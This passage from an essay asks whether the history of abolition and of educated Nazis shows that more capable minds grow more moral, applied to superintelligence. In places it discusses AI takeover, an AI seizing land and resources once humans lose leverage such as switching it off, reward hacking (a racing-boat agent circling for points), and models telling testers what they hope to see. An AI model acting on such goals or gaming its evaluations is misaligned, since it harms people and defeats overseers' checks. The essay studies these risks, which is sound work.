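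The Jamaican revolt of 1831 to 1832 had a more direct effect on British law. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, organised a strike for wages after Christmas, which grew into a rising of up to 60,000 people. The rebels killed fourteen white people. Soldiers and militia killed about 200 rebels, and courts then had more than 300 executed. White mobs burned Baptist and Methodist chapels, and the authorities tried to court-martial two missionaries. This enraged British Baptists and Methodists, many of whom could vote after 1832.

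The revolt was also a sign that slavery would become expensive to defend. Thomas Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, warned the Commons in 1832 that unless it abolished slavery, there would be civil war in the colonies and the English people would favour the slaves. Williams devoted a chapter to revolts and concluded that by 1833 the only choice left was between emancipation from above and from below.

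A revolt in Virginia within six months of Jamaica's had the opposite result. Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher, led it in August 1831, and it killed more than fifty white people. That winter the state legislature debated gradual abolition, rejected it, and forbade black people to preach. One likely reason for the different results is that slave owners dominated Virginia's legislature, while Jamaica's owners had to answer to a Parliament thousands of miles away, whose voters did not own slaves and did not fear being killed in a revolt.

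In the American Civil War, enslaved people gained leverage because both sides needed their labour. In May 1861 three enslaved men working on a Confederate artillery position escaped to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. Its commander, Benjamin Butler, refused to return them, arguing that they were enemy property he could seize. Congress soon wrote a version of his policy into law. About half a million enslaved people reached Union lines during the war, and in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935) the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois called their flight a general strike. Some 180,000 black men served in the Union army, most of them from slave states. President Lincoln, who had begun the war promising to leave slavery alone where it existed, said in 1864 that if he lost these soldiers he would have to give up the war in three weeks.

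In terms of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the nearby army raised u, the value of leaving, for everyone who could reach it. But the army was there because free white voters had elected Lincoln and the South had seceded in response. Enslaved people were able to turn the war against slavery because it had already split the people who ruled them.

### Power as a cause of bad reasoning

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks revolt and reasoning work together. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), a lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, she argues that power distorts moral thinking. People who can make others obey without having to answer to them tend to mistake what they want for what is right. They also hear mostly from people like themselves. Intelligence does not correct this, because a more intelligent slave owner can find better excuses.

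Anderson argues that the correction has to come partly from what she calls contention, which includes petitions, boycotts, strikes and revolts as well as arguments. By making demands that the powerful cannot ignore, those at the bottom show that they are people capable of making demands. Sharpe's followers had organised in secret across a large part of Jamaica, which was hard to reconcile with owners' claims that slaves were content or incapable of freedom. Emancipation then tested the planters' prediction that freed slaves would turn to violence, and the freed slaves mostly took up farming instead.

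Even after emancipation, people could disagree about whether it had succeeded. Plantation owners cited the fall in Jamaican sugar exports as proof that it had failed. Someone who had left a plantation to grow food for her own family would have seen the same fall as a success. If planters had been the only people able to speak, the British public would have heard only about the fall in exports.

Anderson's view explains why the Golden Rule took 88 years to persuade Philadelphia's Quakers, which was a problem for Singer's account. Some of the Quakers judging slavery were slaveholders themselves, and the people they had enslaved had no say in the meeting. But the Quakers eventually forbade slaveholding without a revolt forcing them to, so contention by the enslaved is not always necessary, and Virginia shows that it isn't sufficient either.

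If, as she argues, moral thinking improves when the people it affects can talk back, then a society's reasoning could improve without anyone in it becoming more intelligent. A single mind could also become far more intelligent, and if its power grew as much, nobody could make it listen. One reply is that the bias might be peculiar to humans, who evolved to compete for status and have a reputation to protect. A machine without those motives might judge its own case fairly, which would make it a better judge than a planter, provided it already cared about getting the answer right.

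### Where the weak have no leverage

If people in power held back because they needed or feared the weak, their restraint ends once they do neither. Williams's version seems at first to point the other way, since he argues that Britain freed its slaves when it needed what they produced less than before. Perhaps a superintelligence with no use for human labour would leave us alone.

In the model, an employer has no reason to force or pay a worker whose output is worth nothing (P = 0). How he treats her then depends on whether she has something else he wants. The freed people of Jamaica could feed themselves because they could get land that the planters were not using. But the British colonists who arrived in Tasmania from 1803 wanted the Aboriginal people's land for sheep and had little use for their labour. The Aboriginal people fought back, and by the mid-1830s violence and disease had reduced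 their population from several thousand to about 200, whom the government moved to a smaller island. A superintelligence might likewise have no wish to enslave anyone but still want the land, energy and materials that people live on.

People would have some leverage over an AI while it needed them to run power stations and make computer chips, and while they could switch it off if it behaved badly. Their leverage would resemble that of workers in wartime, and would weaken as machines took over the work. People would also be less likely to get outside help. Enslaved Jamaicans benefited from a British public that had power over their owners, but if one AI became more powerful than everyone else combined, nobody would have such power over it.

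The moral reading is stronger if Drescher is right. British voters in 1833 had little to fear personally from the enslaved, and by Drescher's figures their country had given up a growing business in 1807. In that case, strong people restrained themselves at a real cost, and neither profit nor revolt fully explains why.

It is weaker evidence that reasoning had widened their concern. Kaufmann and Pape think most Britons already considered slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, because it violated a universal right to liberty, but that this belief moved almost nobody to act. They credit the sacrifice mainly to Protestants outside the Church of England, who by 1832 made up about a fifth of the electorate and could decide which party governed. Many of them expected God to punish England for its sins. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as one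 corrupt system that oppressed them at home and the slaves abroad. On this account, they accepted the sacrifice out of fear for their own country and anger at their own rulers. An AI could accept the argument from universal liberty, as most Britons had, without having any motive to act on it that could replace that fear and anger.

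## The case that abolition depended on human nature

Fear of God's punishment and anger at one's rulers are human motives, as are sympathy, shame, a sense of fairness and the wish to justify oneself to others. If arguments against slavery worked only because the people who heard them already had such motives, abolition shows how reasoning affects humans and may be weak evidence about minds without those motives.

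Abolitionists appealed to these feelings constantly. In 1789 the London committee printed a plan of the slave ship Brookes, with 482 people drawn lying side by side. Clarkson reported that the picture instantly horrified everyone who saw it, although readers could have worked out from the ship's dimensions how little room each person had. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", came to feel ashamed of his part in the trade. He became a devout Christian in 1748 and then captained slave ships until 1754, without any scruples about it. He had known for forty years what happened on slave ships when, in 1788, he published a pamphlet against the trade, calling it "a business at which my heart now shudders".

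People had these feelings throughout the millennia in which slavery flourished, so human nature cannot explain why abolition came when it did. The claim is only that abolition could not have happened without human nature.

### Security and threat

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell (2018) try to explain how the same human nature can support both narrow and inclusive moralities. They begin with the water flea. Armour takes energy and slows the fleas down, so some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing.

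Buchanan and Powell think that people develop an exclusive morality, which denies outsiders the concern owed to group members, when they see signs that outsiders may attack them, exploit them, compete for scarce resources or carry disease. Where such signs are rare, people can develop a more inclusive morality. This flexibility would have helped our ancestors, since strangers were sometimes enemies and sometimes partners in trade, marriage or war.

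Some of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who has said in advance which offers he will accept. If the stranger rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Henrich and his colleagues ran the game in many societies and found that people who were used to dealing in markets made much fairer offers. Other researchers have found that hostility to outsiders is more common in countries with more infectious disease. Both findings are correlations across societies, and neither is about slavery.

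Buchanan and Powell conclude that inclusive morality is a "luxury good", which is widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. People can lose it if the threats return, or if they merely believe that the threats have returned. Powerful people sometimes have an interest in spreading that belief. Slaveholders in the American South did this for decades after the revolt in Saint-Domingue, warning that freed slaves would massacre white people. The timing of the British campaign also fits Buchanan and Powell's conclusion. The campaign stalled during the fear of the French Revolution and won the ban on the slave trade only after Trafalgar.

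But plenty of secure societies kept slaves, including the Roman Empire at its most peaceful. Buchanan and Powell can accept this because they claim to identify only necessary conditions for inclusive morality. They think security allows better incentives and moral reasoning to work, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Sauer objects in *Butchering Benevolence* that Buchanan and Powell still concede too much to those who think our evolved psychology tightly limits moral progress.

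A superintelligence might be more secure than any human society has been. If Buchanan and Powell are right, its security would be reassuring only if it had something like our flexible capacity for concern, because security would not make an agent without that capacity more moral.

### Honour

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *The Honor Code* (2010), studied how duelling, Chinese footbinding and Atlantic slavery ended. In a passage quoted in *How Moral Revolutions Happen (They Had A Nightmare)*, he says the arguments against each practice were already well known. He thinks people acted when they came to see the practice as dishonourable.

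Appiah told Big Think that honour is an entitlement to respect under some code. A person with a sense of honour wants to deserve that respect as well as receive it. According to Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, he argues that many British workers opposed plantation slavery, even though they were racist, because it implied that hard physical labour like theirs was degrading. A worker could therefore join the campaign without coming to care more about Africans.

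This helps to explain how people who had long disliked slavery came to act against it, which puzzled Brown. It also makes the workers' support poor evidence that their moral circle had grown. Concern for honour could just as easily lead people to defend slavery. In 1856 Preston Brooks, a congressman from South Carolina, beat the abolitionist Charles Sumner unconscious with a cane in the Senate chamber for insulting his state and a relative, and admirers sent Brooks new canes.

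Reviewers have doubted that honour was as important as Appiah claims. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books, writing about duelling, saw no reason to think that moral argument was irrelevant or that a new code of honour was central. New Humanist's reviewer gave part of the credit to the spread of democracy and the mobilisation of the public, including many women. These explanations are compatible with Appiah's, because a mass campaign needs people who want to join it. But if Appiah is even partly right, some of the people who ended British slavery acted out of concern for their own standing, and a machine might not have that concern.

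### Whether a reason can move anyone by itself

David Hume argued in 1739 that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because you also have to want something. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of your finger. Reasoning can correct your beliefs about what will destroy the world or how to protect your finger, but the preference itself isn't a mistake about anything.

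In a 1979 essay, *Internal and External Reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams made the related claim that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from what already motivates him. Williams later gave the example of a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call him cruel and selfish and wish he were different. But if no amount of clear thinking about her would move him, Williams doubted that we could truthfully say he has a reason to treat her better.

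Williams thought that deliberation can include vividly imagining what something would be like, and that it can change what a person wants. He could therefore accept that argument and stories turned people against slavery. Newton already wanted to obey God and to think of himself as a decent man, so clear thinking could lead him from those desires to his pamphlet, even if it took decades. Williams would deny only that every possible slave trader must have had desires from which clear thinking could lead to the same conclusion.

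Followers of Immanuel Kant disagree. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that whenever you act for a reason, you treat your own aims as worth pursuing. In doing so you value your ability to choose aims, and since other people have that ability too, you are committed to valuing it in them. If she is right, a slave owner who runs his own life while denying his slaves the chance to run theirs contradicts himself, whatever he feels. An AI that pursued its own goals would be open to the same criticism if it denied people the chance to pursue theirs.

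The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. This Caligula thinks his aims matter because they are aims for suffering, and he isn't committed to valuing anyone's freedom, including his own. Korsgaard would answer that he hasn't thought hard enough about what makes his aims worth having. But even if she could prove him irrational, he might still be a very effective tyrant.

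Some moral realists argue instead from moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. If so, a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would be motivated to act on it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% of these philosophers would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

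He also argues that internalism wouldn't help. Suppose a machine says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist can accept that this could happen, but must say that the machine wasn't making a genuine moral judgement. The machine might still be able to write excellent papers on ethics. Internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict what an intelligent machine will do.

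### People who seem to know but not care

Psychopaths provide the closest thing to a test of this dispute. They tend to feel little guilt or sympathy, and many have normal intelligence. If they understand morality as well as other people but care less, then humans, at least, can understand morality without caring much about it. If they don't understand it, caring may be necessary for understanding.

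Early research suggested that psychopaths did not understand how moral rules differ from other rules. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals about acts such as hitting someone and talking in class. Most people think talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting someone would still be wrong. The psychopaths treated both kinds of act as wrong whatever the rules were, and were less likely than the other offenders to mention harm to the victim.

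The psychopaths may have condemned everything to impress the researchers. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues removed that incentive by telling 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asking which ones. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they identified those acts, though some components of the score did. *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, a 2010 paper by Maaike Cima and her colleagues, found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people do. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and her colleagues found only small links between psychopathy and unusual moral judgements.

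Psychopaths' lack of concern may not be fixed either. Harma Meffert and her colleagues (2013) scanned psychopathic offenders' brains while they watched videos of people touching or hurting each other's hands. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the videos felt. The offenders seem to have had some ability to empathise, but to have used it only when they had a reason to.

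On balance, this research suggests that psychopaths lack concern more than knowledge. But picking out the wrong acts on a list is a limited test of understanding, and a Kantian can point out that psychopaths are often reckless about their own futures too, so perhaps they are bad at following reasons of any kind. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett added in 2002 that many autistic people have trouble reading others' feelings but are highly conscientious, which suggests that moral concern doesn't depend on empathy. Later studies weaken her example, because they find that autistic people often feel for others once they recognise their distress.

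The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, takes psychopaths' cognitive deficits as a sign that moral and general learning depend on each other. If so, developers couldn't easily build a superintelligence that was insensitive to ethics without damaging its intelligence. The two kinds of learning may depend on each other in people, whose abilities all develop in one kind of brain, but psychopaths' deficits are weaker evidence about machines, which could be built in very different ways. Dung adds that a machine could have the ability to reason well about morality without using it to choose its goals.

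### What the optimist needs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, says that anyone who expects all highly intelligent agents to be moral needs to be confident of three premises:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
3. AIs that know about morality will base their decisions on it rather than on something else.

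He thinks all three premises might be true but that it would be folly to bet humanity's future on them. The odds fall quickly when several premises must all be true. Someone who gave the first a 70% chance, and each later one a 70% chance if those before it were true, would give all three about a 34% chance.

Moralities other than pleasure maximisation could also make the second premise false. Hendrycks thinks an AI that followed Kant would not kill us or lie to us, but might do little to help us live well. An AI might also follow John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know who in it they would be. Hendrycks notes that people who try this thought experiment rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow, and an AI might leave us out in the same way.

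If abolition depended on human nature, that is mainly a reason to doubt the third premise. It doesn't show that AIs will be immoral, since their makers might give them a concern for people.

Dung gives a reason why reflection might not supply that concern. If you want your football team to win, you have a reason not to start supporting its opponents, because then you would stop helping your team. Similarly, an AI that only wanted paperclips could know that this was a bad goal and still see no advantage in changing it.

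Humans seem to revise their deepest goals, but Dung suggests that our final goals may really be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't reason our way out of. This is hard to reconcile with abolitionists such as Benjamin Lay, who gave up comforts and reputation for strangers, unless much of human life counts as a means to satisfying those drives. Dung's other suggestion, that developers can make an AI system very good at getting almost any reward, is more convincing. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system gets a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. One program learned to steer a racing boat in endless circles because that scored more points than finishing the race. Dung concedes, however, that nobody knows whether a system could learn the full range of a superintelligence's abilities from just any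 reward.

### Where changing goals might end up

Häggström describes goal revision as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks how many places such paths could end. If almost any goal is stable once an agent has it, there are almost as many end points as goals. If every intelligent agent eventually discovers the moral truth and obeys it, there is only one end point. There could also be some number in between, or none if an agent's goals kept changing forever.

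If there were an intermediate number of end points, where an AI's goals ended up would depend heavily on where they started. Developers would have to find out which starting goals lead to good end points and make sure that a superintelligence began with such goals. They would not have to get every detail right, because similar starting goals would usually lead to the same end point.

Suppose every human society would eventually reject slavery if it reasoned for long enough. This would show that people can reach the same conclusion from many starting points. But humans share a capacity for sympathy and a need to get on with each other, so their agreement would not show that agents without these traits would also reject slavery.

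### A little kindness

Nate Soares made a similar point in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Some people think it narrow-minded to want the future to belong to humans, and would be happy for AIs to build a strange and wonderful civilisation of their own. Soares would welcome strange and wonderful minds too, but he argues that caring about them is itself a human value, which an AI won't have unless something puts it there.

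Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, replied that an AI might care about us a little. People care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. An AI that cared only that much might still leave us a trillionth of the universe's resources, which would be plenty. But Christiano also thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

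Christiano summarised an argument by Yudkowsky that human kindness depended on many accidents: our ancestors needed to trade favours, could not track favours and kinship exactly, used empathy to predict each other, and happened to develop religions that encouraged kindness. Christiano found this unconvincing because other minds might become kind by other routes. In Soares's paraphrase, Christiano thinks that because our only example, humans, turned out kind, we might start with a 50% chance that other minds would too, and that details about human history might lower this to 10% but not to 0.1%.

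Soares also doubted that a little kindness would take the right form. He said that if he could help all the world's fish for five dollars, he would rather change them so that they could learn the meaning of friendship than give them what they want now. Christiano replied that most people who wanted to help some creatures would ask them first, and would stop if the creatures hated the idea. But many slave owners said that slavery civilised Africans and saved their souls, and carried on over the objections of the people they claimed to be saving.

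Slavery also shows that a little kindness gives little protection when cruelty is profitable. The planters and merchants presumably had the ordinary human capacity for sympathy, but it did not stop them from profiting from slavery. Christiano's argument is strongest where an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing us. Another commenter asked why an AI that picked up a trace of human kindness would not also pick up some of the human enjoyment of power over others. A slave owner with both traits might feed his slaves well and still refuse to free them.

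### Coherent goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives the most detailed reply to Hume's side. He starts by noting that even "maximise paperclips" is a vague goal. It leaves open whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if there is no paper left for it to hold. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so a superintelligence would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

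This seems impossible if Hume is right, because an agent would need some further standard to improve its final goal, and that standard would then be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well all of an agent's goals and beliefs fit together. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think he has found better goals, not just a better way to get what he always wanted.

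Petersen then argues that coherence would lead an AI to consider others. An agent making long-term plans has to cooperate with its future selves, and for software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Nor is there one between the AI's earlier versions and the people who designed it, or between those people's goals and everyone else's. So in working out its own goal, the AI would try to make everyone's goals fit together, which Petersen thinks is very close to ethical reasoning. It would conclude that people wanted *useful* paperclips, and that turning people into paperclips would defeat the purpose.

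The step from the designers to everyone is the weakest. A planter who inherited an estate and hoped to pass it on might have seen his own aims as continuous with his father's and his son's, while treating the aims of the people he enslaved as obstacles. Knowing that the line between himself and others was blurred would not have required him to give everyone equal weight. A person can also make his views consistent by dropping the principle that protects others, as Fitzhugh did in defending slavery.

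Petersen admits that his argument fails for an AI whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

### Learning morality from human writing

Unlike Hume's finger-protector and Gibbard's Caligula, language models learn from what people with human feelings have written. If abolition depended on human nature, this could be an advantage, because the models might acquire some of the dispositions that made the arguments against slavery persuasive.

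Heylighen thinks language models have no drive to dominate, because living things acquired that drive by competing to survive, while developers select AI systems for being useful. He also expects the models to absorb human values along with human knowledge.

A language model can learn what people value without sharing those values. To predict human writing well, it has to be able to continue both a speech by the abolitionist Frederick Douglass and an essay by the pro-slavery writer George Fitzhugh, so it needs an accurate picture of both men's values. The values that guide the model's own behaviour depend on how developers train it afterwards and on what its users ask for.

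Heylighen says that language models have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". He thinks these preferences lack the persistence that human values get from the body's need to maintain itself. This partly weakens his reassurance, because a system without lasting drives of its own wouldn't want to enslave anyone, but it might not have a lasting objection to slavery either.

However, acquired preferences may be enough. Most people alive today learned their opposition to slavery from parents and teachers, and it is no less sincere for that. If an AI reliably protected people even when this made its task harder, whether the AI felt anything would matter little to them. Tests can partly check whether an AI is this reliable, though a system that can model human morality well can also predict which answers its testers hope to see.

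Even if such training works, its success would not support the forecast that greater capability will make AIs kind. A language model trained only on what Europeans had published by 1700 would have learned from some critics of slavery, but from far more writers who took it for granted. A more capable model would have predicted all of these writers more accurately, and could have written a better defence of slavery as well as a better attack on it.

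## Whether more capable people and societies opposed slavery sooner

If growing capability widened moral concern, as stated in step 2, richer or better educated societies should have turned against slavery sooner than other societies with as much to lose from ending it. Within a society, the most capable people should have opposed slavery before that view became popular, and kept opposing it when doing so hurt their own interests. Schooling and social class should not fully explain the difference between their views and other people's.

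### Science, shipping and slaves

The slave trade grew alongside European science and finance. Isaac Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and the Bank of England opened in 1694. Between 1676 and 1700, traders put about 720,000 Africans on ships to the Americas. Between 1776 and 1800, when James Watt was selling steam engines and Antoine Lavoisier was founding modern chemistry, they put about two million on ships, the most in any quarter-century. *Global African Diaspora of Slave Origin* (2023) takes these figures from SlaveVoyages, a database of slave-ship journeys. Misevich, Domingues and colleagues, who created the database, report in *A digital archive of slave voyages details the largest forced migration* (2017) that before 1820 four enslaved Africans crossed the Atlantic for every European.

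Some of the new capability served the slave trade directly. Insurers and lenders spread the risk of long voyages, and from the 1780s many slave ships had copper-covered hulls, which lasted longer in tropical water. Isaac Newton held shares in the South Sea Company, which had a contract to supply slaves to Spain's colonies. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that separated cotton fibre from its seeds, made cotton profitable to grow across much of the American South. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

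For about three centuries, Europeans and their descendants grew more capable and enslaved more people. Someone who accepts step 2 can reply that learning first increases what people can do and only later improves what they want. Even so, the delay lasted long enough for traders to carry off more than 8.6 million people by 1800.

### The Dutch and the British

The Netherlands is a hard case for step 2 because it was long ahead of Britain in most of the ways that ought to matter. In the seventeenth century it was the richest country in Europe per person, and Britain did not overtake it until around 1800. In 1780 about 85% of Amsterdam's bridegrooms could sign their names, compared with about 60% in England, although city figures tend to be higher than national ones. Yet *The Political Economy of Slavery in the Dutch Empire* reports that Dutch involvement in slavery peaked at roughly the time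 when the Dutch had an outsized role in world trade and finance.

The Dutch ended their slave trade in 1814 because Britain made this a condition of returning the colonies it had captured. After abolishing slavery in 1863, they made freed people in Suriname work under contract for another ten years.

The Dutch had access to arguments against the slave trade. A Dutch edition of John Newton's pamphlet against the trade appeared in 1788, the same year as the original, and one of Equiano's *Interesting Narrative* followed in 1790. In 1789 the States of Holland, the assembly that governed the richest Dutch province, acknowledged that people in neighbouring countries thought the trade violated human rights. It declined to discuss the point and said the colonies had to have slaves. The Dutch also had no more to lose than the British. They freed about 45,000 people in 1863, while Britain's act of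 1833 had covered about 800,000. Some of the money to compensate Dutch owners came from crops that the government forced peasants in Java to grow.

Janse (2015), in *‘Holland as a Little England’?*, found more Dutch protest against slavery than earlier historians had noticed, but it stayed small and cautious. Agents of the main British antislavery society visited the Netherlands at least eight times between 1840 and 1858 to encourage mass petitions and public meetings. Dutch sympathisers often thought these methods unsuitable for their country, and many people on the Continent resented British lectures that came with naval searches. If Janse is right, Britain and the Netherlands differed more in political habits than in the ability to follow an argument.

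Literacy predicts the order of abolition a little better across Europe. The economic historian Carlo Cipolla estimated that around 1850 about 90% of adults could read in Sweden, about 70% in England and Wales, a little over half in France and a quarter in Spain. Britain abolished colonial slavery in 1833, Sweden in 1847, France in 1848 and Spain in 1886.

The pattern does not hold outside western Europe. Chile abolished slavery in 1823 and Mexico in 1829, when most of their people could not read. In the United States, about nine in ten white adults could read, but slavery did not end until 1865, and it took a war to end it. Russia was one of the least literate countries in Europe, but in 1861 it freed more than 20 million serfs, whom landowners had often bought and sold much like slaves. Chile and Mexico had few slaves left to free, so the cost of abolition may have mattered more than literacy.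 Britain does not fit that explanation well, because it abolished slavery even though doing so was expensive.

The record fits step 2 better over a longer period. Almost all lasting abolitions came in the two centuries when wealth and schooling grew fastest, and the last countries to act, including Saudi Arabia and Mauritania, had very few schools until shortly before they did. But foreign pressure against slavery also grew in those two centuries, and it often reached the countries with the fewest schools last. We therefore can't tell from the overall timing whether education or imitation did more to end slavery.

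### Who campaigned and who defended slavery

Thomas Clarkson is one excellent individual example of step 2. In 1785 Cambridge University held a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. Clarkson had won a prize the year before and entered mainly to win another. He read what he could find about the slave trade and won. On the road to London afterwards, he decided that if what he had written was true, somebody should put an end to the trade.

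Most of the people who supported his campaign were not scholars. Drescher (1986) argues in *Capitalism and antislavery* that ordinary free people, including working men and women, played a decisive part in ending slavery for the first time in history. In 1833, when no British university admitted women, a single petition from women carried about 187,000 signatures. The Church of England's main missionary society, whose governors included bishops, owned a sugar plantation in Barbados and the enslaved people who worked on it. The petitioners had less to lose from abolition than the society did, so this comparison can't show that schooling made anyone morally worse, but it also gives no sign that the best educated people led the opposition to slavery and others followed.

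Educated people also wrote defences of slavery. In *Proslavery* (1987), the historian Larry Tise studied the lives of 275 American ministers who published such defences. Ministers were among the best educated people in the country, and Tise found that they wrote nearly half of all the defences published there. He also traced much of the argument to conservative New England, where few people owned slaves. Writers on both sides tended to be educated, since uneducated people seldom publish books. Tise's study therefore shows that well-educated people could still defend slavery, but not that education made them more likely to.

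One defender of slavery, Jacobus Capitein, had been a slave himself. Traders took him as a child from what is now Ghana, and he later studied theology at Leiden, the leading Dutch university. In 1742 he defended a Latin dissertation arguing that slavery was compatible with Christian freedom, and its Dutch translation went through several printings. He then became chaplain at Elmina, a Dutch slave-trading fort on the African coast. He may have believed his argument, or he may have seen that a young African with no money could hardly become a Dutch minister by attacking Dutch trade.

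In medicine, the best-known example is Samuel Cartwright, a physician who practised among planters in Mississippi and Louisiana. In 1851 he reported to Louisiana's medical association that he had discovered "drapetomania", a mental disease that made slaves run away. He advised owners to prevent it by keeping slaves well fed and submissive, and by whipping any who became sulky without cause. He claimed that a second disease made slaves work carelessly, and that nearly all free black people had it because no white person directed them. He supported these theories with claims about the lungs, blood and nerves.

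Biographers say that Cartwright trained under Benjamin Rush, a Philadelphia physician who had published an attack on slavery in 1773. If so, two men with much the same medical education took opposite positions on slavery. In 1856 the journalist Frederick Law Olmsted mocked drapetomania, Cartwright's supposed disease that made slaves run away. He pointed out that white indentured servants had often run away too, and suggested that the disease might have come from Europe. Olmsted needed only ordinary good sense to see the problem with the diagnosis. Cartwright had the training to see it, but his neighbours and the owners of his patients did not want him to.

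Opposing slavery in words was also much easier than giving up slaves, as Jefferson's life shows. Robert Carter III, a Virginia planter of the same generation who was less known as a thinker, signed a deed in 1791 to free more than 450 people over the following years. He had joined the Baptists after a religious experience. Two men prove little about planters in general, but if a lack of intelligence had been the main thing keeping Virginians from freeing their slaves, Jefferson should have been among the first to free his.

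### Educated Nazis

Nazi Germany is a second test, because it was one of the best educated countries in the world. Aaronson grants that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but he calls them "mostly mediocrities" who resented first-rate colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions.

Education alone clearly did not keep people out of the Nazi party. The Nazi student league won control of the national student union in 1931, before Hitler had the power to force anyone to support him. The historian Michael Kater estimated that about 45% of German doctors joined the party, compared with roughly a tenth of the population. Most doctors and party members were men, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. In January 1942, fifteen officials met at Wannsee in Berlin to coordinate the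 murder of Europe's Jews, and eight of them had doctorates.

Training in philosophy did not help either. In *Nazi Philosophers*, Schwitzgebel (2010) examined what German philosophy professors did under the Nazi regime and tentatively concluded that nobody forced them to join the party, and that many joined out of enthusiasm or to help their careers. At least 19% of those who were not Jewish belonged to the SS or the SA, the party's two paramilitary organisations, or worked with its chief ideologist, Alfred Rosenberg. In a later count, 58 of 179 philosophers (32%) had joined the party, compared with an estimated 21% to 25% of German professors overall.

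Aaronson's claim is about the very best minds, so these percentages don't refute it. But there were more exceptions than his two. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had won Nobel Prizes in physics before they became prominent Nazis. Oswald Teichmüller, whose work mathematicians still use, led a student boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures in 1933. Gerhard Gentzen, one of the most important logicians of the century, joined the SA that year and the party later. Aaronson also says that Martin Heidegger was just the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi. That may be a fair view of Heidegger, but if we discount eminent Nazis for being the wrong sort of thinker, it becomes hard to find exceptions to Aaronson's claim.

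He is also encouraged that many brilliant scientists worked for the Allies, and thinks the more moral side attracted them. Several of those he lists, such as Leo Szilard and Lise Meitner, were of Jewish descent and had fled for their lives. Their presence on the Allied side shows that persecuting talented people hurts a country's war effort, but it doesn't show that talent led them to better values, because the Nazis had not given them a choice. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army while running forced-labour camps of its own.

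### Bright children and tolerant adults

The best evidence for a link between intelligence and moral views comes from studies that test children and question them again decades later. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) used a representative sample of 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. They took intelligence tests at age 10 and answered questions about race, working women, social issues and politics at 30. The researchers used these answers to estimate a single underlying tendency towards liberal views.

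Deary and his colleagues report a strong association between intelligence at age 10 and liberal views at age 30. Educational qualifications accounted for part of it, since brighter children tended to stay in education longer, but the social class of people's jobs accounted for none. This counts against the idea that intelligent people hold tolerant views only because they have comfortable jobs. However, the study used estimates of underlying traits, which remove measurement error, so the association looks stronger than it would between test scores and answers to single questions.

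Other papers that seem to confirm the result are less independent than they look. *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment* (Schoon and colleagues, 2010) studied 8,804 Britons born in 1958, who were tested at 11 and asked about their attitudes at 33. *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* (Hodson and Busseri, 2012) then reported that lower childhood intelligence predicted more racism, largely because lower intelligence was associated with conservative ideology. It used two British data sets with 15,874 people in total, which is exactly the sum of the two earlier samples.

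In a broader review in 2015, the psychologist Emma Onraet and her colleagues combined 23 studies with about 27,000 participants and found a weaker average correlation, of −0.19, between cognitive ability and prejudice. Differences in ability therefore account for roughly 4% of the variation in prejudice, which would put Aaronson's angle between intelligence and good goals at about 79 degrees.

Even this small link may be due largely to the times people live in. In 1980s Britain, teachers and broadcasters mostly condemned racism, at least in public, and cleverer children tend to pick up such norms faster. The sociologist Geoffrey Wodtke (2016) tested a related idea using several decades of surveys of more than 20,000 white Americans. Those with higher verbal ability were less likely to express prejudice and more likely to support racial equality in principle, but no more likely to support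 a range of policies meant to bring it about. He also found that the link between ability and tolerance emerged only gradually.

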